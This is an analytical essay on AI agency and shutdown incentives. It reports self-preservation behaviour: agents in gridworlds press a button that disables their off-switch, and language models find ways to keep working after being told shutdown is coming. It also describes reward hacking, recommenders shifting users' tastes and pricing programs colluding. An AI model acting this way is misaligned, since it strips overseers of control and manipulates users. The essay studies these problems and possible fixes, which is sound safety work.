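Other lists of conditions for agency also leave out self-representation. The list in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) consists of interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and behaviour guided by goals. One account the paper draws on adds that an agent must be an individual distinct from its environment. The robot meets that condition too, because it can be distinct from its environment without representing itself that way.

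Pauer-Studer (2016), in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, replies that the robot's beliefs and desires are only metaphorical and that it is not an agent in the full sense. On this account, a full agent considers whether it has a reason to act on a desire, and assesses its own ends.

Pauer-Studer develops the point with a case that List and Pettit discuss, in which three judges decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable only if they were obliged not to do something and did it.

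| | Was there an obligation? | Did the defendant do it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers to the two questions contradict its verdict, so the court has to decide whether to vote on the questions or directly on the verdict. Pauer-Studer holds that a real agent makes this kind of choice based on its values and its understanding of what kind of body it is. The robot can't choose its procedure because its program already sets it.

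This objection concerns attitudes towards one's own ends and a conception of oneself. It identifies an important ability that courts have and the robot lacks. But Pauer-Studer accepts that beliefs and desires describe the causal mechanism of acting, and the claim that a machine can act on preferences requires only that mechanism. The objection may also lead to a regress, because a court that chooses how to vote must use some procedure to make that choice, and it can't have chosen every procedure it uses. At some point it must apply standards it didn't choose, as the robot does.

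### Frankfurt's spider and Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt drew the best-known distinction between having desires and wanting to act on particular ones. His 1971 article described two drug addicts. One hates the addiction and wants not to act on the desire for the drug, even when he does act on it. The other has no view about which desires he should act on. Frankfurt called the second addict a *wanton*, and argued that only a creature that wants certain of its desires to move it to action is a person. Ward quotes the phrase "essential to being a person" for these second-order attitudes.

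Frankfurt thought that a wanton may reason extremely well about how to get what it wants, but doesn't care whether its wants are worth having. The coffee robot, the chess engine and the bottle robot would be wantons in this sense, if they have desires at all.

In a later article, Frankfurt compared a spider walking across the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling on strings. The legs may follow the same pattern, but only the first spider moves them itself. Frankfurt took this to show that the difference between acting and being moved is not unique to people, and he did not suppose that the spider reflects on itself.

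Philosophers have mostly studied agency by starting from human intentional action, and Pacherie (2026) argues that this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms. Pacherie examines the minimal conditions for those simpler forms before turning to conscious agency.

Frankfurt's distinction can be stated in terms of world states. For the robot to want to stop preferring coffee to tea, its states would need to include a variable for its own preferences, and its utility function would have to rank states partly by that variable. The robot would therefore need a self-model that includes what it wants. Simply preferring coffee to tea doesn't require this variable. Ward (2025) knew of no study that had tested an AI system for this kind of self-reflection, and found it unclear whether any current system could plausibly be described as engaging in it.

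### Are a machine's goals only ascribed?

John Searle, who found McCarthy's talk of a thermostat's beliefs absurd, denied that computers have any goals of their own. People call a dry lawn thirsty without meaning that it wants water. A printed sentence does have a meaning, but only because people give it one. Searle thought that a program's goals likewise exist only in relation to the people who write, use or interpret the program. In a 2014 review of two books about computers, he argued that a machine can't be truly malicious unless it is conscious, because otherwise its motives aren't real.

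Searle held that a mental state must at least be capable of becoming conscious, but he did not require a self-model or second-order desires. He thought it obvious that dogs have beliefs and desires.

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of what it does. In List (2025), *Can AI systems have free will?*, beliefs are representations of what things are like, and desires are representations of a target state, rankings of such states or assignments of utility to them. List argues that free will requires acting on beliefs and desires, having alternatives to choose from, and controlling the result. On this account, consciousness isn't necessary for free will, because a being that behaved exactly like a person without experiencing anything would meet all three conditions. Nor is it sufficient, because a passive machine that only had experiences would meet none of them.

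List also answers the objection that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. If we can't explain a system well without attributing goals to it, that is evidence that it really has them, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity is real. Dennett sometimes treats having goals as nothing more than being successfully explained in this way, whereas List treats the explanation's success only as evidence of goals, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

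List does not extend this to every machine. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the move its objective function scores highest, but also as a system with a fixed rule that takes it from each position to the next. List considers the second description equally good and by some standards simpler, so he sees no need to call the computer a choice-making agent. He says the same about the thermostat.

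This makes it harder to cite List in support of preferences in narrow systems, but his reasoning doesn't rely on the computer's lack of self-awareness. He also notes a possible reply, that if we must mention the objective function to define the fixed rule, we haven't really eliminated the choice. That reply is strong for a program that searches, because nobody could write out its rule position by position. The only manageable way to state the rule is that the program plays the move with the best score.

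Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask in *AI Wellbeing* what the leading theories of belief and desire imply about machines. In Robert Stalnaker's version of one widely held view, wanting something means tending to do whatever would produce it if one's beliefs were correct. On that theory, even a simple reinforcement-learning agent could have beliefs, provided it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goal.

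Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where programs built around a language model keep written records of what they observe, want and plan. One program started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there and worked their answers into its plans. Without the goal, little would connect these conversations.

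Smallville is a poor test of whether preferences require a self-model, because each program starts with a written description of its own job, relationships and goals. The simple learning agent is a better test because it has no such description, and Stalnaker's theory doesn't require one.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge opposing views that tie belief and desire to experience. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain experiences, so a machine without experience could be at most a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something to be the case means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so an unconscious machine couldn't want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely from duty and take no pleasure in it. They add that if an advanced alien species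 arrived, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious.

The alien example may not persuade a defender of the hedonic theory, who can say that we would attribute desires to the aliens because we assumed they felt something. The example of duty is harder for the defender to explain. Both sides are arguing about consciousness rather than self-awareness, and a machine that felt pleasure could satisfy even the hedonic theory without representing itself.

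Searle made a more radical argument, which would apply to forecasting and ranking as well as desires. He claimed that whether something is running a program depends on an observer. If an observer can match molecules to symbols freely enough, he argued, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If he is right, a machine would rank a win above a draw only under an observer's interpretation, and an observer could interpret the wall as doing the same.

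David Chalmers and others answered that a system runs a program only if it is organised so that it would also have gone through the right states if its input had been different. Lc0 is organised this way. If its user lowers the value of a draw, it can switch from a quiet move to a sharp one, and anyone who knows the numbers can predict the switch. Nothing in the wall corresponds to that setting. Searle could still insist that the engine doesn't *want* to win, but the disagreement would then be about the word "want" and about experience, because the engine compares the results either way.

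### Ngo's list

Alignment researcher Richard Ngo lists six abilities involved in being goal-directed. The first is self-awareness, by which he means that a system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects it. The others are considering many possible plans, choosing between them by their outcomes, caring about effects that are large or distant, being internally unified, and adapting plans as circumstances change.

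Ngo treats each ability on the list as a matter of degree rather than a requirement, and expects some AI systems to score very high on some abilities and very low on others. He suggests that a satellite navigator chooses by outcomes to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around congestion, but has the other abilities only slightly if at all. He also imagines an AI trained on abstract, third-person data, which might develop a very sophisticated model of the world that leaves out the AI and its outputs.

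Ngo also uses the list to work out which AI systems would seek power as a means to their goals. A system that doesn't know it is part of the world is less likely to notice that its own resources could help it reach those goals. The list therefore describes a highly agentic system, not the minimum for having a preference. Ngo uses "self-awareness" to mean a self-model so basic that he attributes it in some degree to most animals. It has little to do with Frankfurt's second-order desires, and Ngo doesn't mention consciousness.

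### AIXI and the anvil

Most of the machines considered so far are narrow, but in theory a general agent can also do without a self-model. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical description of such an agent. It can learn to pursue reward in any environment that a computer could simulate.

At every step AIXI sends out an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. At step k it chooses

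a_k = argmax Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) Σ_q 2^{−ℓ(q)}

Here e is a percept, r is the reward it contains, and m is the last step. The final sum covers every program q that, given AIXI's actions as input, would produce all the percepts so far and the future ones under consideration. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and shorter programs count for more. The formula alternates between AIXI's best action and the possible percepts, much as minimax alternates between two players, but it weights the percepts by probability instead of using the worst case.

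Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen of an office. In the first, which is 20 bits long, the door always opens, while in the second, which is 23 bits long, it locks in the afternoon. The shorter program gets 2³ = 8 times the weight, so AIXI assigns a probability of 8/9 to the door opening in the afternoon. If AIXI finds the door locked one afternoon, it rules out the shorter program.

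AIXI forecasts, ranks and selects, but it ranks the rewards it receives rather than states of the outside world. Nobody can run it, because no computer can check every possible program, but researchers have run approximations that learned simple games such as a version of Pac-Man.

AIXI is as general as an agent can be, yet it has no model of itself as an agent. Its hypotheses are programs that take actions as input and output percepts, so AIXI always chooses from outside the world they describe. A hypothesis can include a robot arm that moves when AIXI sends a command, and even a metal box full of electronics. But no hypothesis can contain an exact copy of AIXI, because every hypothesis is computable and AIXI isn't.

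Suppose someone could build AIXI, and its metal box sat under an anvil that AIXI could drop by pressing a button. AIXI's formula counts only programs that keep producing percepts up to step m, whatever happens to the box. It might predict that the camera would go dark and the reward would fall to zero, or that something interesting would appear. Either way, it would still plan actions to take after the anvil fell. This is the *anvil problem*, and AIXI can't learn from the mistake, because the first drop would destroy it.

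Trainers could try to prevent this by punishing AIXI whenever it went near the button. It would then learn that approaching the button lowers its reward. That helps with dangers the trainers have thought of. But it doesn't teach AIXI that destroying the box ends its choices, so the lesson may not carry over to a new danger such as a flood.

In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter proposed a way to interpret AIXI's formula as including an estimate of the probability that AIXI will die. Some programs stop producing percepts before step m, so they drop out of the sum. Their weight can be read as that estimate, and every future in which AIXI dies contributes a reward of zero.

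Suppose AIXI expects a reward of 0.7 at each of ten remaining steps. Staying alive is then worth 7 and dying is worth 0, so it avoids death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth 10 × (−0.3) = −3, and AIXI prefers to die. Adding or subtracting a constant from a utility function normally leaves preferences unchanged, but here it changes the value of every outcome except death. Martin and colleagues also proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of survival rises over time, since each step it survives rules out programs that would have stopped there.

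Even on this reading, AIXI has no good way to learn what would kill it. One program might output nothing after the box is crushed, while another outputs a dark screen. Both fit all of AIXI's past percepts equally well, so its choice between them depends on which is shorter.

In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant address the general problem by comparing two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside, with a clear line between player and game, and never has to think about himself to play well. AIXI is in the same position. Emmy, like any machine that someone builds, acts in the real world. She is made of the same material as everything else, is smaller than the world she has to model, and can be damaged or changed by it.

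Their argument applies to the self-model and to knowledge of one's own situation. For a physical machine with broad goals, success depends partly on its own hardware, so a forecast that leaves the hardware out will sometimes be badly wrong. AIXI is therefore a poor guide to how such a machine should work. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues described a variant that can include agents like itself in its hypotheses, though it relies on an equally idealised device. But the anvil problem is a forecasting problem. AIXI presses the button because it predicts more reward that way, so it is still acting on its preferences when it destroys itself.

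### Self-reports without settled preferences

Language models may show the opposite combination, with some knowledge of themselves but preferences that are hard to establish. Ward describes a 2025 study in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions without ever describing the behaviour in the training data. The models could still describe themselves as inclined to take risks. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, cite experiments by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues in which models reported some of the preferences behind their decisions with measurable accuracy. The researchers had trained these preferences into the models, such as how much natural light should count when choosing a flat, so the results don't show that models have stable preferences without such training. Models' preferences may also be unstable. Ward notes that language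 models may change their behaviour because of irrelevant features of a prompt, and Yoshizawa and Kanai cite a 2026 study in which what a model was told about its identity influenced both its behaviour and its reports about itself. These studies concern knowledge of one's own behaviour and, at most, a limited form of introspection. Yoshizawa and Kanai caution that accurate reports don't by themselves establish introspection or a self. They propose testing whether an agent keeps its commitments when no current instruction supports them and keeping them means giving something up.

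## Can a narrow system resist shutdown or influence people without a model of itself?

A system may not need a self-model to resist shutdown, even though people who fight to survive know whose life is at stake. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, warned that unless its designers were very careful, even a chess-playing robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. A robot that has been switched off plays no more chess, so any action that allows a shutdown scores very low by the robot's own standard. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this logic.

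The talk is about "sufficiently powerful" systems, and Omohundro expects nearly all of them to model themselves in detail so that they can improve themselves. But the argument about being switched off doesn't depend on such self-models. It requires a state in which the machine has stopped, an action that changes the chance of reaching that state, and planning or training that takes into account what the machine loses by stopping.

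Ordinary chess engines have no action that affects their own power supply. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the European research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, rejects Omohundro's warning on similar grounds. The post accepts that a military drone that had learned chess might kill its opponent, since its actions aren't limited to the board. But a narrow system can operate in a very small environment that still includes an off switch.

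### The arithmetic of an off switch

Suppose a robot on a small grid earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. The direct route takes 6 steps, but it crosses a square where a safety system halts the robot half the time, and a halted run scores 0. A 10-step detour passes a button that disables the safety system.

EU(direct) = 0.5 × (50 − 6) + 0.5 × 0 = 22

EU(detour) = 50 − 10 = 40

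The robot takes the detour and presses the button. The calculation doesn't represent the robot as a thing that exists and could stop existing. "Halted" is just a state that yields no more reward, and the calculation would be the same if the risk were getting stuck in mud.

The robot would leave the button alone if the safety system halted fewer than one run in eleven, because the direct route would then be worth more than 40, or if the detour took more than 28 steps. If the designers put the button behind a wall, the direct route is the robot's best option, even though the safety system still halts half its runs. If they leave halted runs out of the average, the direct route is worth 44 and beats the detour.

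A robot can also have an incentive to be shut down. If the goal were worth only 5, a completed direct run would score −1, so the robot would score higher if the safety system halted it.

### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned this problem into a test for learning programs. A warehouse robot has to go through a narrow corridor, where it sometimes needs to stop to avoid hitting workers. One square in the corridor has a 50% chance of halting the robot, and a button elsewhere disables that square.

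The direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42, while the route via the button takes 12 and scores 38. A halted robot keeps losing 1 point per step until the run ends at step 100, so the direct route is worth only 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29 on average. A separate safety score, hidden from the robot, counted only the runs without a halt, and on that score the direct route is better, 42 to 38.

They trained two kinds of small neural network. One, called A2C, learned to press the button. The other, called Rainbow, ignored it.

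The difference comes from how each program learns. A2C adjusts its behaviour based on how its own runs turn out, including the halted ones. Rainbow stores a value for each action and updates it using the best action available next, like the first learner in the small maze. When the safety system halts the robot, it replaces the robot's chosen move, left, with a move up that gets it nowhere. Rainbow learns that moving up from this square is useless, but its value for moving left still comes from runs in which left worked, so the halted runs don't affect it. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to change their code slightly so that Rainbow recorded the move the robot made instead of the one it had chosen.

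Both networks receive the grid as a table of numbers that represents the robot as an object, like the walls, the goal and the button. Neither network has a built-in search procedure or world model, so A2C's detour may be a pseudoconsequentialist habit. Training alone can teach a program to disable its off switch, whether or not the program predicts what the switch does.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes another way to remove the incentive. While people control the robot, its learning program continues to earn reward in a simulation, processing the simulated data as if it came from the real world. In the simple example, a halted run would then score 44 like any other, so the detour would waste four steps. Just switching off learning during a halt may not be enough, because the robot still collects less reward if doing so ends the run.

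Researchers have since tested language models, which are broad systems, on the same narrow grid problem. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 a map and the rules of movement, without mentioning safety. The model took the 12-step route through the button, and kept doing so after reflecting on the rewards from earlier runs. When it also received a warning each time it stepped on the button, it switched to the 8-step route within three rounds of three runs each.

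In Gallego's method, the model writes down what it has learned as rules for its next attempt. One rule was "avoid cell B: it is a dangerous hazard. Cell I is safe" (B is the button and I is the square that halts the robot). The rule produces the right behaviour on this grid, but it describes the button as a danger to the robot and doesn't mention that people might want to be able to stop the robot. There is therefore little reason to expect the rule to work with a different kind of off switch.

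A good safety score can be even more misleading. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models only the grid, the symbol for the robot and the list of moves. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an almost perfect safety score of 41.27. According to its records, it took the letter I for an item to collect and moved the robot straight onto it. When the robot froze there, the model concluded that the item "must have been picked up". It had not recognized the halt, so it did not resist it.

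### From one button to a general tendency

Alexander Turner and colleagues argued that the incentive to avoid shutdown also arises outside grids with buttons. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticizes their argument, explains that the argument treats shutdown as a state that can lead only to itself. A robot that shuts down therefore gives up every other option. Suppose a robot can switch itself off or go to one of three rooms and stay there. If each of these four end states is equally likely to be the one it values most, switching off is the best choice in only one case out of four. This result depends on how many states the robot can reach, and it holds even if the robot has no model of itself.

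Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that they offered little argument for this step. The off-switch robot illustrates the gap, since it disables its safety system in a world with no resources to gather.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) criticises a later version of the argument, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Their version assumes that a trained system is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the states it visited during training. We then can't infer from its training how it values new states. Thorstad compares this to assuming that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes might well steal an albino snake. Leading AI systems handle new cases better than that because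 they learn general features such as theft.

The objection is much stronger for language models than for small networks trained on a single grid. In another of Leike and colleagues' tests, two programs learned to steer a robot across a lake of lava by a bridge. When the researchers moved the bridge by one square, both programs behaved erratically, sometimes running the robot straight at the lava.

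Thorstad also argues that a shutdown request gives a machine information. A dog that wants to eat something disgusting may still drop it when asked. Similarly, a machine that cares about people's welfare and receives an urgent request to stop has reason to think that carrying on could be disastrous. This argument is weakest for narrow systems. The warehouse robot's model includes the halt but not the workers it might hit, so a halt can't give it information about them.

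Thorstad discusses an experiment on language models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that separates shutdown resistance from concern for oneself. Schlatter's team asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found ways to continue in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had been told to finish the problems. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the models stopped resisting. An unfinished task and an unclear instruction therefore seem to explain much of the behaviour.

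### Recommenders and their users' tastes

The same arithmetic applies when the state a program can change is a person's taste. Suppose a news app can show a user calm articles, which the user opens 50% of the time, or sensational ones, which the user opens 40% of the time on the first day. If a day of sensational articles gives the user a taste for them, the user opens 80% of them from the second day on.

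Over one day, calm articles get 0.5 clicks and sensational ones get 0.4. Over ten days, with one article a day, calm articles get 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks and sensational ones get 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6. A program will change the user's taste if it learns from ten-day totals, but not if it learns from single days. The program needs no concept of persuasion or of itself, because the user's taste is a state that affects later clicks, as the disabled halt affects later steps.

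*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that long-horizon training gives recommenders a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. It proposes checking for this before release by training a model of how users' preferences change on records of past behaviour, then using it to predict how a new recommender would change those preferences. Designers can compare the prediction with "safe shifts", such as the way users' tastes would drift without the recommender, and penalise larger changes. In simulations, recommenders trained with such a penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

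Training on short-term results may not completely remove the incentive to influence people. If a company tests ten versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the most clicks after a month, a version that happens to change people's tastes in ways that lead to more clicks has an advantage. The company has selected for long-term influence even if it trained every version only to get the next click.

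Clicks can rise because an app's audience changes, even if no one's taste does. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes changing what a given user likes from changing who the users are. For example, a media outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive away moderates. If half of an app's users open 20% of its articles and the other half open 60%, the average is 40%. If the first half leave, the average rises to 60%, even though the remaining users' tastes haven't changed.

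*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* also points out that removing a recommender's incentive to change users' tastes does not prevent it from changing them by accident. Rewarding the system for keeping tastes fixed could be worse, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, such as reading a convincing article.

Field experiments show how feeds affect people, but not why ranking programs select the posts they do. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months during the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Critics later noted that Meta, which owns both platforms, had temporarily changed its ranking around the election, so the comparison may not reflect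 the usual feed.

A 2026 study of X by Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that users who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, while switching in the opposite direction had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after switching it off. Turning a recommender off may therefore fail to reveal an influence it has already had. The study does not show that X's program promoted those accounts *because* changing users' views would produce more clicks later. Showing that would require access to the program's training, or a test in which changing users' views no longer produced more clicks.

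### Pricing programs

Pricing programs can also learn to influence what happens next. In a 2020 simulation, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price each side had set. It stored a value for each price it could choose after each pair of previous prices, or 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 values in total. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

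The researchers measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 if the programs compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a single firm selling both products would. It was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. If a firm would earn 100 under competition and 200 under monopoly pricing, each program would earn between 170 and 190 in that range.

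When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back. That response makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose a program earns 8 per round at the high price. If it undercut its rival, it could earn 12 once, but then only 4 in each of the next three rounds before prices recovered. It would gain 4 in the first round and lose 12 over the next three. A program that takes later rounds into account learns to keep its price high, although its table contains no explanation of the rival's response.

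Economists disagree about how worried to be. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues examined the same kind of program in 2022 and saw no immediate reason for alarm, partly because the programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn and a real market is unlikely to stay the same for that long. But Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved in work published in 2025 that when one seller commits to a standard learning algorithm and a rival then optimises against it, prices can approach the monopoly level even if neither program threatens to punish the other. Banning strategies that punish price cuts would therefore not be enough to keep prices low.

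The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose after stations apparently adopted pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. We would expect this pattern if the programs had learned to avoid competing. But the researchers inferred which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices, and they could not inspect the programs, so the evidence that margins rose is stronger than the evidence for why.

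### Changing what the machine ranks

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes to remove the incentive to resist shutdown by changing the machine's preferences. As described in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, the machine would prefer one history to another only if shutdown comes after the same number of steps in both.

In this proposal, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a grid where the agent has two steps before shutdown, enough to reach a coin worth 2. Pressing a button delays shutdown by one step, which lets the agent reach a coin worth 4 instead. An ideal agent presses the button half the time. It takes the larger coin if it has pressed the button and the smaller one if it hasn't.

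To train this behaviour, the researchers run the agent through the same grid many times and reward each coin by

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin and m is the most the agent could have collected in a history of the length it chose. Dividing by m makes the best short history worth as much as the best long one. The other factor discourages the agent from choosing the same length repeatedly. In that factor, λ is a number below 1, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length.

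Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent pressed the button on its first run. Pressing it again multiplies the second reward by 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, while not pressing it multiplies the reward by 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random each time.

Outside such grids, an action rarely determines when shutdown will happen and only makes some times more likely than others. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, the agent would then add up how well it does at each possible shutdown time and ignore how likely each time is. Suppose someone plans to switch off the coffee robot at noon. If the robot doesn't interfere, it delivers 5 cups by noon, or 10 by evening if the person forgets. Blocking the switch takes as long as one delivery, so the robot would then deliver 4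 cups by noon or 9 by evening. The chance of stopping at noon is 90% if the robot allows shutdown and 10% if it blocks the switch.

| | Average number of cups | Sum over both lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Block the switch | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5 | 4 + 9 = 13 |

A robot blocks the switch if it maximises the average, but allows shutdown if it has Thornley's preferences. With those preferences, it acts as if it can't affect when it will be switched off, so it won't give anything up to delay shutdown. This doesn't require a self-model either. Cullen and colleagues' small agents receive the number of steps left as part of their input.

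On new grids, the small agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for choosing randomly between lengths. For the lengths they chose, they also collected coins 11% to 18% more effectively than agents with ordinary rewards. A summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a further test in which language models could accept a loss to influence when shutdown happened. Training roughly halved the average probability of doing so, from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. This is progress, but an agent that fully satisfied Thornley's conditions would never accept such a loss.

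The main objection is that these preferences make a machine less useful. Thorstad points out that the agent keeps choosing at random however much it could gain from more time. In the coin example, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, while the ideal agent averages 3. If the far coin were worth 100, the first agent would collect 100 and the ideal agent would average 51. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives both agents a perfect score, because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. They acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to the usual meaning of "useful", but maximising that total would require a preference for longer histories. Thorstad doubts that shutdown resistance is dangerous enough to justify this loss of usefulness.

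Some of this loss is by design, since the agent gets the extra coins by delaying its own shutdown. The loss also shrinks when every action leaves some chance of each length, because the agent then doesn't need to choose at random. The agent can still give up a small gain now for a larger one later, as long as the larger gain doesn't depend on making shutdown less likely.

Ignoring the chance of shutdown can also make a machine reckless. Suppose the coffee robot can save time by going through a fire door and setting off the alarm. It would deliver 6 cups by noon, or 11 by evening if nobody switched it off, compared with 5 or 10 without the shortcut. Someone would almost certainly switch it off, but the robot still prefers the shortcut because 6 + 11 is more than 5 + 10. Supporters of the proposal reply that people could switch the robot off and retrain it to care about alarms. That works for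 a coffee robot, but it is less reassuring for a machine that could do lasting damage before anyone reached the switch.
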